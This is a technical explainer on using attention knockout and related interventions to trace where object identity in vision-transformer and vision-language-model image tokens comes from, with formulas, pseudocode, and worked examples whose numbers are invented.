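# Attention knockout as a test of where object information in image tokens comes from

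## How an image token can come to carry an object's identity

A vision transformer is a neural network that divides an image into small square patches and represents each patch with a vector called an image token. The network updates these vectors layer by layer, and by the later layers many of them carry information about what the picture shows. A simple classifier given the vector of a single patch can often identify an object in the image, sometimes even when the patch lies on the wall behind the object. Attention knockout is a method for finding out how the information got there. The experimenter prevents chosen tokens from receiving information from chosen others and measures what changes. The conclusions such an experiment can support depend on how a vision transformer moves information between patches.

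### From patches to tokens

The standard design comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). It cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ patches of $P \times P$ pixels, so a 336-pixel square with 14-pixel patches becomes a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. The network flattens each patch's pixel values into a list, multiplies the list by a learned matrix, and adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The result is the image token before the first layer. This is the only stage at which the token depends on just its own patch's pixels and position.

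A stack of layers follows, 12 in the smallest of the original models and 32 in the largest. Each layer begins with self-attention, in the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave it for machine translation. From every token $i$ the layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each by multiplying the token by a learned matrix. It then compares the query of token $i$ with the keys of all tokens and mixes their values accordingly:

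$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

$d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The fraction is the softmax function, which turns raw scores into positive weights that sum to one. "Token $i$ reads token $j$" means that the value of $j$ enters the output for $i$ with weight $a_{ij}$. A layer runs several such operations, called heads, in parallel and combines their outputs.

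The layer adds the combined output to the token, and then adds the output of a small two-layer network, the MLP. Leaving out a normalization step, the update for the vector $z_i$ is

$$z_i' = z_i + \mathrm{Attn}_i(z_1, \dots, z_N), \qquad z_i^{\text{new}} = z_i' + \mathrm{MLP}(z_i')$$

The MLP processes each token separately. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) divides a layer into token-wise and cross-token operations, and attention is the only cross-token one. Any information a token holds about pixels outside its own patch must therefore have come through attention, which is why blocking attention is informative.

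Each layer adds new content to the vector that already holds the old content, without keeping the two separate or recording where each part came from. Over several layers, information can also pass from one token to another through an intermediate token, called a relay token. For example, if token B attends to token A in layer 3 and token C attends to B in layer 4, C may now hold information from A that came through B, even though C never attended to A.

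How early the exchange starts depends on the encoder. In *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026) measured the average distance over which tokens attend to one another in a masked autoencoder, an encoder trained to reconstruct images from a quarter of their patches. The distance was roughly 80 to 120 pixels in every layer, on images 224 pixels wide. In ordinary vision transformers, attention is more local in the early layers and reaches farther in later ones.

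### Tokens that hold global information

Besides the image tokens, most encoders have a class token (CLS). It starts as a learned vector that doesn't correspond to any patch, attends to the image tokens in every layer, and ends up as a summary of the whole image that a classifier can use. The image tokens also attend to the class token. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, identify this as a direct route by which global information gets into background patches.

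Some image tokens come to serve a similar purpose. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that in large encoders about 2% of tokens have vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These high-norm tokens mostly sit on plain background, where a patch looks much like its neighbors, and they hold little information about their own patch and much more about the whole image. The paper proposed adding a few extra tokens, called trained registers, during training. The encoder can store global information in them instead of in image patches, and they are discarded at the output. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes a way to add such tokens to a model that has already been trained. Some papers also use "register tokens" to mean the high-norm image tokens themselves. Registers don't make the remaining image tokens local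 again. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, report that background patches still resemble the class token even though registers remove the high norms.

### What reaches the language model

Much of the work on object information concerns LLaVA, a vision-language model that answers questions about images in text. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it by joining an existing vision encoder to an existing language model, Vicuna. The encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and stayed frozen while LLaVA was trained. An adapter maps each of the encoder's output vectors into the space of word embeddings, and Vicuna receives the results alongside the words of the prompt. The widely studied successor, LLaVA-1.5, takes images at 336 pixels and replaces the original linear adapter with a two-layer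 MLP (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). Its encoder has 24 layers and its 7-billion-parameter language model has 32, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026).

Attention follows different rules in the two halves. In the encoder, every token can read every other. In the language model a causal mask applies, which Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, write as a matrix $M$ inside the softmax:

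$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ collect the queries, keys and values of all tokens. The entry $M_{ij}$ is zero if token $j$ is at or before token $i$, and minus infinity if it comes later, which makes the attention weight from $i$ to $j$ zero. Experimenters block attention between chosen tokens in much the same way. When the image comes before the question, the question tokens can attend to all 576 image tokens, but no image token can attend to the question. Each image token can attend to other image tokens only if they precede it, so a token from the top row cannot receive information from the bottom row at this stage.

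An image token may well carry an object's identity before it reaches the language model. By then it has passed through more than twenty encoder layers in which it could attend to the entire image. The adapter processes each token separately, so it adds no information from other tokens. Calling a vector "the token for the upper left corner" therefore describes where its patch was, and only loosely what the vector contains.

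An experiment in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) used images of shapes, each holding a letter, on a blank canvas. When all text tokens were blocked from attending to the box around one shape, in every layer of the language model, the model still named that shape's letter in 100% of cases. When they were also blocked from attending to every image token nearer to that shape than to any other, it still did so in 84.2%. According to the paper, the encoder had spread the shape's content over distant image tokens. That probably explains most of the result, but the block applied only to text tokens, so image tokens later in the sequence could still attend to the box inside the language model and pass its content on to the text tokens.

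Some current models, such as Gemma 4 and Fuyu, have no encoder. They project patches straight into the language model, so their image tokens enter it without having exchanged any information. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) shows that such tokens stay much closer to their pixels. An attack on Gemma 4's image tokens recovered a five-character code from a page in 21 of 24 cases, while the same attack on the encoder-based Qwen3-VL never recovered it. In an encoder-free model, all exchange between patches takes place in the language model, where an experimenter can block it by blocking attention.

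### Three sources of the same word

Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a lawn, with a leash lying in the grass, and an annotator's mask marks the dog's pixels. Image tokens whose patches overlap the mask are object tokens, and the rest are non-object tokens. The experimenter states how much overlap is required, and this choice affects how some patches are labelled. Ma and colleagues count a patch as foreground if it contains at least one foreground pixel, while another group might require a majority. The patches whose label depends on the rule, which are part fur and part grass, belong to boundary tokens. If a classifier reads the word "dog" from a token, whether on the dog or on the grass, the word could have come from three places.

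An image token's information about an object's identity could be derived locally. In the strict sense, this means the network computed it from the pixels of the token's own patch. A 14-pixel square of a dog's brown fur is seldom enough for that, since it could equally be part of a rug. In a weaker and more realistic sense, the information is local if it comes from the dog's own region, with the tokens for muzzle, ear and leg exchanging information. Modern encoders do a great deal of this pooling within an object. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict attributes of one part of a bird from features of another. With the encoder DINOv3, features from the wrong part worked almost as well as features from the right one. Head and wing colors are correlated across species, which could explain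 some of this. But this leakage between parts fell substantially when the encoder had to process each part in isolation, so a good part of it must come from exchange between tokens. Strictly local information about a whole object is therefore rare in the later layers, and a claim that identity is "local" usually has to be meant in the weaker sense.

An image token could also get an object's identity through information broadcast from other tokens. For example, a token on the grass near a dog can attend to the dog's tokens and pick up information that its own pixels don't contain. That information may arrive directly, or through another grass token or the class token.

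An image token may also carry an object's identity because the model inferred it from context. If a dog is painted out of an image, the lawn and the leash still suggest one. Aniraj and colleagues cite earlier findings that image classifiers learn to recognize a cow by its pasture, and that some remain accurate with the object removed altogether, provided the test images share the biases of the training images. Neo and colleagues note that vision-language models also sometimes name an object from context after noise has covered it. Context can supply the identity in tokens on the object too. For example, the token for a blurred brown patch in the middle of the dog can encode "dog" because attention brought in information from the leash.

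Replacing the dog in an image with a cat, while leaving everything else unchanged, would separate broadcast from context inference. The information broadcast to the grass tokens would change to "cat", but anything inferred from the leash would still indicate "dog". A single vector can hold both kinds of information, along with some local content.

### Why a probe cannot separate them

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal vectors. If it can predict "dog" from a grass token, that token contains information correlated with dogs. Any of the three sources would produce this result (the local one through a few pixels of fur at the edge of the patch). Shrivastava and colleagues found that single patch tokens in their masked autoencoder begin to cluster by image class around layers 9 and 10 of 12, and they attribute this to self-attention. But the classes included speedboats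 and mosques. Most patches around a speedboat show water, and a token that represents water well already helps to tell speedboats from mosques, whether or not attention has brought it information from the boat's patches.

An instance-retrieval study from October 2026 removes that particular ambiguity. Meivar, Kedem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Resolution*, rendered 3,021 three-dimensional objects at five camera distances, always against the same plain gray. The task was to find the same object again among thousands of renders by comparing feature vectors. Recall at 1 is the share of queries for which the closest match is the right object. In one comparison they varied which tokens went into the vector:

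| Tokens used for matching | Recall at 1 |
|---|---|
| Class token | 0.845 |
| Patches inside the object's box | 0.793 |
| Background patches, without those near the boundary | 0.620 |
| All patches | 0.617 |
| All background patches | 0.583 |

Tokens from bare gray patches contain enough information to identify the object more often than not. Boundary tokens do not seem to be responsible, since leaving out patches within two steps of the object raised the score from 0.583 to 0.620. Meivar and colleagues credit long-range attention, with good reason, because a gray patch has the same pixels in every render and the background has no contextual clues to the object, such as a lawn or leash.

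Still, pooling background patches does not by itself test that explanation, because nobody blocked the attention route to see whether the score would fall. Some object information could also enter the average without attention. The object's outline determines which patches count as background, and every token carries its position, so averaging a different set of positions for each object leaves a trace of its shape. Trimming the boundary does not remove this trace, because the trimmed region follows the outline too. This cue seems unlikely to account for a recall of 0.620 across changes in camera distance, but the experiment does not rule out a contribution. It also does not show whether object information reached the background tokens directly from the object's tokens or through the class token, and Meivar and colleagues do not name the encoder used for these particular figures.

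Keeping a patch's pixels fixed while changing its surroundings is a more direct test of where a token's information comes from. In *Object Context Leaves a Halo*, Kumar and Jain (2026) did this with 900 photographs, encoding each patch once within the full image and once within a crop that left its pixels untouched. The tokens of DINOv2, a widely used self-supervised encoder, changed between the two, and at intermediate layers tokens for background 4 to 16 pixels from an object changed 32 to 67% more than those for background at least 64 pixels away. Much of this difference reflected position, because objects tend to sit near the center of photographs. When Kumar and Jain compared patches at the same image position, the difference vanished in encoders without trained registers and shrank to 8 to 20% in encoders with them. They acknowledge that a few object pixels in the nearest patches may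 explain part of what remains. Even without these confounds, the result would show only that a background token depends on its surroundings, not that it holds the neighboring object's identity.

### Storage and origin

Finding "dog" in a grass token also does not show that the model uses that information. When asked what animal is in the picture, a vision-language model may use only the dog's tokens, even if a probe could read the same answer from a hundred grass tokens. Neo and colleagues considered two hypotheses about where the information the language model needs might be. It could be in the tokens at the object's location, or in high-norm background tokens that hold global content. Experimenters can decide between these by removing tokens and checking whether the answers change. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports this test on three models and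 places the essential information "within the object boundaries".

That finding shows where the dog's identity is stored, but not where it came from. Before reaching the language model, the dog's tokens passed through many layers in which they could attend to the grass, the leash and the class token, so removing them also removes any information they gained from other tokens. Likewise, proving that attention carried the dog's identity into the grass tokens would not show that the model relies on the copy there.

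An experiment on object information in image tokens may therefore test either of two things. The first is which tokens hold the information that the model uses to answer. The second is whether that information came from the object's own region, from a transfer by attention, or from the rest of the scene.

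## Which intervention answers which question

An experimenter can remove an object's information at five places between the pixels and the answer, then measure how much this weakens a readout of the object's identity, either a probe on chosen tokens or the model's own answer. The result has a different meaning at each place because the tokens have already exchanged more information when the removal comes later. The five compare as follows for the photograph of the dog on the lawn.

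| Intervention | If the readout falls | If it does not fall | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the dog's pixels | It depended on those pixels | The rest of the scene is enough, or traces of the dog remain | Which tokens held the identity, and how it got there |
| Drop the dog's tokens before the first encoder layer | The remaining tokens depended on the dog's patches | The remaining patches are enough | In which layers and by which route the dog's patches contributed |
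| Block attention between dog and lawn tokens in the encoder | Exchange between them contributed | The readout did not need this exchange, or the information took another route | With a probe as readout, whether the language model uses the information |
| Replace the dog's tokens at the encoder's output | The answer depended on what those tokens held | Other tokens held enough | Where any token's information came from |
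| Block attention to the dog's tokens in the language model | Later tokens needed to read them in the blocked layers | Other tokens or other layers supplied enough | Where the dog's tokens got their information |

### Removing the object before the encoder

Removing an object from an image tests whether the rest of the scene is enough to identify it, and often it is. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* removed objects from photographs with an inpainting program, which fills the hole with plausible background, and then tested three models. When asked to list the objects in the image, the models still named the missing one in 27 to 45% of cases. When asked whether that object was in the image, they answered yes in 56 to 70% of cases. The yes-or-no results probably include a general tendency to answer yes, so they overstate how often the models inferred the object from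 context.

That study and Neo and colleagues, who covered the object with noise, ran their main experiments only on photographs in which the model named the object before the removal but not afterwards. This ensures that the answer depends on the object's pixels. But it discards the photographs in which context alone is enough for the model to name the object, so these experiments cannot estimate how often a model relies on context.

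When an experimenter covers an object to remove it, the model also responds to the cover. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small squares of photographs and found that a convolutional network's predictions shifted toward a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A fall in accuracy after such a removal may therefore come from the black squares. With a vision transformer, the experimenter can instead drop the tokens of the unwanted patches before the first layer, without replacing them. Jain and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the bias, and *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) treats it as removing the bias altogether. However, the remaining tokens still carry their positions, so the gap among them has the object's outline.

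In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) dropped either the object's tokens or the context's tokens from the input of an image classifier, then read the class from the remaining tokens. Without the object's tokens, the others can use only information from the scene and any object pixels at the edges of their patches. Without the context's tokens, the object's tokens can use only information from one another. The readout fell in both cases but did not disappear. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) isolate tokens to the same degree by blocking all attention to and from the unwanted tokens in every layer, which they call early masking.

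### Blocking attention inside the encoder

If dropping the dog's tokens lowers the readout on the lawn tokens, the lawn tokens depended on the dog's patches in some way. Blocking attention can narrow down how, because it leaves the dog's tokens in place and cuts only chosen connections in chosen layers. The experimenter can also block one direction at a time, for example by stopping the lawn tokens from attending to the dog's tokens while the dog's tokens still attend to the lawn's.

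Vilas and colleagues compared two ways of blocking attention in their classifier. Class information almost disappeared from all the image tokens when they could not attend to one another. It did not change when they could attend to one another but not to the class token, so the image tokens in that model did not need the class token to get class information.

If blocking attention causes no drop in performance, the result is hard to interpret when the information could have taken another route through a relay token. A drop can also mislead, because cutting a token off from a fifth of its usual sources gives it a mixture of inputs that did not occur in training, and that alone may hurt performance. Blocking the same number of connections that do not involve the dog gives a rough estimate of this effect.

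Even a clean drop in a probe's accuracy is evidence only about what the tokens contain, not about what the model uses. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated that when models answered questions about an object's color, material or shape incorrectly, the image tokens contained the evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's. To learn whether a model uses what attention carried to the lawn's tokens, the experimenter has to block the transfer in the encoder and check whether the model's answers change.

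### What interventions after the encoder can test

Replacing the dog's tokens at the encoder's output tests where the model stores the information it uses, but not where that information came from, because the encoder has already mixed the patches' contents. This is the main limit on the published removal experiments with vision-language models. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) make the same point about late layers in general in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to experiments that overwrite a network's internal vectors.

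Aniraj and colleagues measured how much the timing matters. They compared right and wrong parts on birds and faces, and took the difference in average precision. On faces, with CLIP's encoder, the difference was 0.040 when they selected each part's tokens at the output and 0.272 when they isolated the part in every layer. Selecting tokens at the output thus did little to separate information by location. They tested parts within one object, and the effect may differ in size between an object and its background.

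Blocking attention in the language model has the same limit, because the image tokens already contain information from one another when they reach it. But it can show in which layers the text tokens take information from the dog's tokens. Neo and colleagues blocked only the last prompt token from attending to the object's tokens, so information could still reach it through the words of the question. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* prevented this by blocking every token after the image. In both cases, information could still pass through later image tokens.

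Removals before and after the encoder are most informative when compared. Suppose that painting out the dog stops the model from recognizing it, but replacing the dog's output tokens in the same photographs does not. The model then needs information from the dog's pixels but can get it from other tokens, so attention in the encoder must have copied the dog's identity to them.

Photographs that have passed the filter meet the first condition by construction. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, the models still listed the object in 19 to 33% of such cases after every token that overlapped it was replaced with an average vector. This looks like partial copying, but the models may instead be guessing from the leash that a dog is there. They have less reason to guess this when the dog is painted out, because an inpainted lawn is much stronger evidence of its absence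 than an average vector is. A fairer test would encode the painted-out photograph and replace the dog's tokens with the ones from the same positions.

Blocking attention can show that the lawn tokens depend on the dog's tokens, and replacing the lawn tokens can show that the answer depends on them, but these two results together don't establish that the answer depends on the copied information. The answer might depend on the lawn tokens simply because they show a lawn. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates the problem with a boulder rolling toward a hiker. The boulder makes the hiker duck, and ducking keeps the hiker alive, yet the hiker would also have lived if there had been no boulder. To test the whole chain, the experimenter can replace the dog's output tokens and, in the same run, block the transfer from dog to lawn in the encoder. If the model loses answers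 that it still gave after the replacement alone, and keeps them under an equally large control block, it was getting them through that transfer.

### What each source predicts

With a probe as the readout, the three sources of object information make different predictions for the dog's tokens and for the lawn's.

| Source of the identity | Readout at object tokens | Readout at non-object tokens |
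|---|---|---|
| Locally derived, strict sense | Survives even if each token reads only itself | Absent, except in boundary tokens |
| Locally derived, weaker sense | Survives if the object's tokens read only one another | Absent |
| Broadcast | Not applicable, though information sent out may return | Disappears if these tokens cannot receive from the object, and also if the object is painted out |
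| Context inference | Disappears if the object's tokens cannot read the rest; survives painting out | Survives both the block and painting out |

The most important comparison for background tokens is in the lower right corner of the table. Vilas and colleagues considered the same two explanations, broadcast and learned context, for the class information they found in context tokens.

Painting out the dog leaves the pixels in the lawn patches unchanged, so any change in their tokens must have arrived through attention. But inpainting also adds a patch of invented grass, which the lawn tokens can attend to. Blocking attention is still useful because it leaves every pixel unchanged and can be limited to a few layers. If the two methods agree, the result is less likely to be an artifact of either one.

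### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A probe chooses among 80 equally common object classes, so guessing gives 1.25%.

| Tokens probed | Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Intact | 52% |
| Background | Cannot receive from the object's tokens by any route | 21% |
| Background | Object painted out | 19% |
| Object | Intact | 88% |
| Object | Read only one another | 70% |
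| Object | Each reads only itself | 12% |

For the background tokens, the block lowers accuracy by 52 − 21 = 31 points, which count as broadcast information. With the object painted out, accuracy is still 19 − 1.25 = 17.75 points above chance, and these points count as context inference. The remaining 21 − 19 = 2 points have no clear source. They could come from object pixels in boundary tokens, which painting out removes and the block does not, or from the outline of the blocked region. Inpainting could also have removed a useful clue, such as the dog's shadow, or the gap could be noise.

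The score drops by 88 − 70 = 18 points when the object tokens can no longer read anything outside the object. The obvious explanation is lost context, but some of the drop could also come from losing information that the object tokens had sent to the background and would have read back later, or from the knockout disrupting the model. Confining each token to its own patch lowers the score by another 70 − 12 = 58 points. Those points come from exchange within the object, which is local only in the weaker sense. Strictly local information accounts for the remaining 12 − 1.25 = 10.75 points.

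These results support the conclusion that more than half of the probe's above-chance accuracy on background tokens depends on information transferred from the object. They don't establish whether the language model relies on that information.

The 1.25% baseline is right only because the example makes the classes equally common. If a third of the photographs showed people, a probe that always answered "person" would score 33%, and the 19% accuracy left after painting out the object would not be evidence of context inference.

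### Why the shares need not add up

The 31 points are what the background tokens lose when the broadcast stops but the context remains. This loss equals the broadcast's contribution only if the broadcast and the context never provide the same information.

Suppose instead that context is enough to identify the object in 20% of photographs, that broadcast information is enough in 40%, and that the two are independent (these numbers are invented too). Accuracy with both sources available is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 52%. Blocking the broadcast lowers it to 20%, a fall of 32 points, while removing the contextual clues lowers it to 40%, a fall of 12. The two falls add up to 44 points, 8 short of the full 52, because in 8% of photographs both sources work and losing either one changes nothing. The worked example removes the broadcast first and attributes the remaining accuracy to context, so its method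 would assign all 8 points to context. Removing the context first would assign them to the broadcast. Neither order is more correct, so it is best to report the accuracy in every condition, including the one with both sources removed.

Mueller calls this problem overdetermination. When several causes are each enough to produce an effect, removing them one at a time fails to reveal them. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* contains an example. One of its models, InternVL-3.5, receives each photograph both as a reduced whole and as high-resolution tiles. Removing the object's tokens from the whole view lowered classification accuracy by 9.5 points, removing them from the tiles lowered it by 6.6, and removing them from both lowered it by 50.1. The paper describes this as synergy rather than redundancy, but for classification, redundancy seems the better word, since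 either view alone is almost enough.

The separate drops can also add up to more than the total drop. If a blurred brown patch and a leash identify a dog only in combination, removing either one destroys the identification, so the two drops add up to twice the drop from removing both.

A network can also compensate for some of the damage during the experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when the attention heads that normally do a task are disabled. In one study they cite, the backup made up about 70% of the loss, so the measured fall was under a third of the disabled part's normal contribution. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) removed information about the order of objects in a row from the encoder's output, and found that the language model's middle layers partly rebuilt it.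 Identity may behave differently, because a language model can infer order from the token sequence but has no similar clue that an object is a dog once every trace of the dog is gone.

### Putting information back

Every experiment so far removes something to test whether it was necessary. The reverse test inserts internal vectors from a run with the object into a run without it. If the object's identity comes back, the inserted vectors were sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first kind of test noising and the second denoising, and show with a small example that neither can replace the other. If either of two components can produce the output, removing one has no effect, but restoring one to a run that lacks both brings the output back. If the output needs both components, removing either one destroys it, and restoring only one has no effect. Redundant copies of an object's identity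 are an example of the first case, so insertion can find copies that removal misses.

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* used this test to find the attention heads that deliver object information to the prompt's tokens. It ran 50 photographs with the object present and with the object painted out, copied one head's output from the first run into the second, and computed a mediation fraction:

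$$\mathrm{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{src}}}$$

$P$ is the perplexity of the correct answer, which falls as the model gives that answer a higher probability. The base run has no object, the source run has the object, and the patched run is the base run with the inserted vectors. For example, if the perplexities were 9, 3 and 4.5 respectively, the fraction would be (9 − 4.5) / (9 − 3) = 0.75, so the head would close three quarters of the gap. The fraction can be negative if the inserted vectors make the answer less probable.

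The same method can test copies in the background. The experimenter encodes the photograph with the dog and the one without it, then gives the language model the lawn tokens from the first and all other tokens from the second. This reverses the fairer replacement described earlier. If the model's answer now includes a dog, the lawn tokens are sufficient to produce that answer. The test also shows where the information came from. Once boundary tokens are excluded, the lawn patches have identical pixels in both photographs, so anything the insertion adds must come from the dog's pixels and have reached the lawn tokens through attention, directly or through relays. Inserting the dog's own tokens would not show the information's origin, because the pixels in those patches also differ.

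Cui and colleagues ran a similar test for spatial order. In images of three colored squares, they exchanged the tokens of the left and right squares with those from another image. This did not reliably change which square the model treated as the left one, but it did when they also exchanged the strips of background around the squares. The background tokens therefore held part of the information the model used to determine the order.

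Other experiments insert an object that the photograph never contained. *Concepts Are Distributions* (2026) replaces a marked group of tokens at the encoder's output, 150 of 576 in one illustration, with vectors built from the stored statistics of a real object. *When Do Frozen VLMs Respond to Image-Free Object-Token Edits?* (2026) represents each object by a single token, averaged over the object's region, and copies such tokens from one scene to another. Since the encoder has already mixed information between patches, a copied token can carry some information from its original scene. The paper reduces this shared information by subtracting half of the image's average vector from each token.

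Insertions of this kind show what information is enough for a language model to report an object, but not whether the model uses that information in an ordinary photograph. A model might report a dog when the lawn tokens are its only evidence, yet make no use of them when the dog's own tokens are present. Replacing the lawn tokens in the intact photograph would not settle the question, because the model could still report the dog from the dog's own tokens alone. The experimenter needs to test all four combinations, with the dog's information present or absent in the lawn tokens and in the dog's own tokens.

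## How to block attention between object and non-object tokens

An experimenter blocks attention by changing the scores from which a layer computes its attention weights. Geva, Bastings and colleagues introduced this technique, which they named attention knockout, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) to study how language models recall facts. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" and blocked attention from the last position to the subject's name over a range of layers. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60%. Neo and colleagues later applied the technique to LLaVA's language model, and the same change to the scores works in a vision encoder.

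### The procedure

The edit needs a set of readers $R$, which are the tokens that should lose access, and a set of sources $S$, which are the tokens they should no longer read. With $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$ as the score between reader $i$ and source $j$, the blocked attention weights are

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij} + B_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(s_{im} + B_{im})}, \qquad B_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & i \in R \text{ and } j \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

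As under the causal mask, the blocked weights become zero, and the softmax spreads the full weight of one over the tokens that remain readable. In pseudocode, stopping the lawn from reading the dog looks like this:

```
sources = tokens whose patches contain any dog pixels
readers = all other image tokens

for each layer:
    for each head:
        scores = Q K^T / sqrt(d_k) + the model's own mask
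        if layer in chosen_layers and head in chosen_heads:
            scores[i, j] = -infinity  for i in readers, j in sources
        weights = softmax(scores) over the keys j
        head_output = weights V
    finish the layer as usual

measure the readout, and compare it with an unblocked run
```

Every reader must keep at least one readable token, normally itself, because otherwise the softmax divides zero by zero.

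Boundary tokens should be included among the sources and should not count as background in the readout. A looser overlap rule leaves part of the object readable. *Cloak* (Piseno, Tevet and Liu, 2026) used this kind of mask to hide a robot's gripper from its own wrist camera, so that a control model trained with one gripper would work with another. It stopped all tokens from reading the gripper's patches in every layer of the encoder. It masks a patch only if more than half of its pixels show the gripper, so a patch with 98 gripper pixels out of 196 stays readable. It also widens the pixel mask slightly beforehand, which reduces the problem. A few leftover pixels may not matter for a robot, but in a test of where information comes from, they let other tokens keep reading information from the object.

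If the encoder and the language model use different grids, the experimenter has to build the sets separately for each. InternVL-3.5, for example, merges each 2 by 2 group of encoder tokens into one before the language model, according to *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*. A merged token can therefore be a boundary token even if none of its four original patches was.

Most knockout experiments block attention in all heads at once. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested one head at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and in 80% of cases no single head accounted for more than 5% of the answer's score. Many heads contribute to the answer, and others can compensate when one is disabled, so a null result from a single head is weak evidence that the head doesn't matter. Kim and colleagues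 instead disabled a random 75% of the heads, repeated this 10,000 times per image, and fitted a linear model that predicts the answer's score from which heads were active.

An experiment on selected heads also needs a comparison with randomly chosen ones. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* identified 32 "gaze heads", which tend to attend to the object that the model will name next. The paper blocked nearly all attention to the image, except at one earlier token and in the gaze heads at a colon. The model still gave the expected answer in 95.1% of cases, compared with 4.8% when random heads replaced the gaze heads.

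The blocked layers must come before the layer at which the experimenter takes the readout. A search for promising layers can violate this rule. Kumar and Jain looked for layers in which attention to an object changes along with nearby background tokens. In DINOv2 without trained registers, the strongest association was between attention in layer 5 and background tokens after layer 7. With registers, it was between attention in layer 10 and background tokens after layer 9. Kumar and Jain point out that in the second case the attention cannot have caused the change in the tokens, because layer 10 runs after layer 9. A knockout in layer 10 would therefore leave those tokens unchanged.

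### Direction

In an image of a dog on a lawn, preventing the lawn tokens from attending to the dog tokens tests whether the lawn tokens need information from the dog. Blocking attention in the other direction tests whether the dog tokens need information from the scene. Both blocks remove the same number of connections, but the second removes a much larger share of each affected token's sources. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, object tokens make up 8% of LLaVA's image tokens on average, or about 46 of 576, which leaves 530 for the background. Either block then removes 46 × 530 = 24,380 connections per head and layer. If the tokens can also attend to the class token, each background token loses 46 of its 577 sources, about 8%, while each object token loses 530 of 577, about 92%. A larger drop in the second experiment is therefore weak evidence that the object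 depends more on the scene than the reverse.

Papers describe the direction of blocked attention differently, which makes it easy to misread. Neo and colleagues write of blocking attention "from" object tokens "to" the final token, following the flow of information. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* writes of removing attention from later tokens to the object tokens, following the query to the key. Both mean that the later token cannot attend to the object tokens. A figure caption in the latter paper names image tokens as the queries, while its method section names the tokens after the image. Stating which tokens are queries and which are keys avoids the confusion.

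The experimenter also has to decide whether to isolate the object's region as a whole or each patch separately. A test for locally derived information in the weaker sense isolates the region. The dog's tokens can attend to one another but to nothing else, not even the class token, which could otherwise pass them information about the rest of the scene.

When Vilas and colleagues blocked all attention between patches in their classifier, the share of final-layer tokens from which the correct class could be decoded fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, about chance for 1,000 classes. The image tokens could still attend to the class token, but this did not restore decoding, perhaps because the class token was now collecting its information from damaged tokens. The result shows that strictly local information is not enough to identify the class in that model. It does not show that the object's region needs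 the background, because the same block also stops tokens within the object, such as those for a dog's muzzle and ear, from attending to each other.

### Relays

Object information can still reach a background token indirectly when direct attention is blocked, as in a model with three tokens and two layers. The object token starts at 1, and the background and class tokens start at 0, so any value above 0 in the background token came from the object token. In each layer, every token adds to itself the mean of all tokens it can read, including itself. After layer 1, the object token is 1 + 1/3 = 1.333 and the class token is 0 + 1/3 = 0.333, whether or not the background token is blocked from reading the object token.

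| What the background token cannot read | Its value after layer 1 | Its value after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is blocked | 0 + (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.333 | 0.333 + (1.333 + 0.333 + 0.333)/3 = 1.0 |
| The object | 0 + (0 + 0)/2 = 0 | 0 + (0 + 0.333)/2 = 0.167 |
| The object and the class token | 0 + 0/1 = 0 | 0 + 0/1 = 0 |
| The object, in layer 2 only | 0.333 | 0.333 + (0.333 + 0.333)/2 = 0.667 |
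| The object, in layer 1 only | 0 | 0 + (1.333 + 0 + 0.333)/3 = 0.556 |

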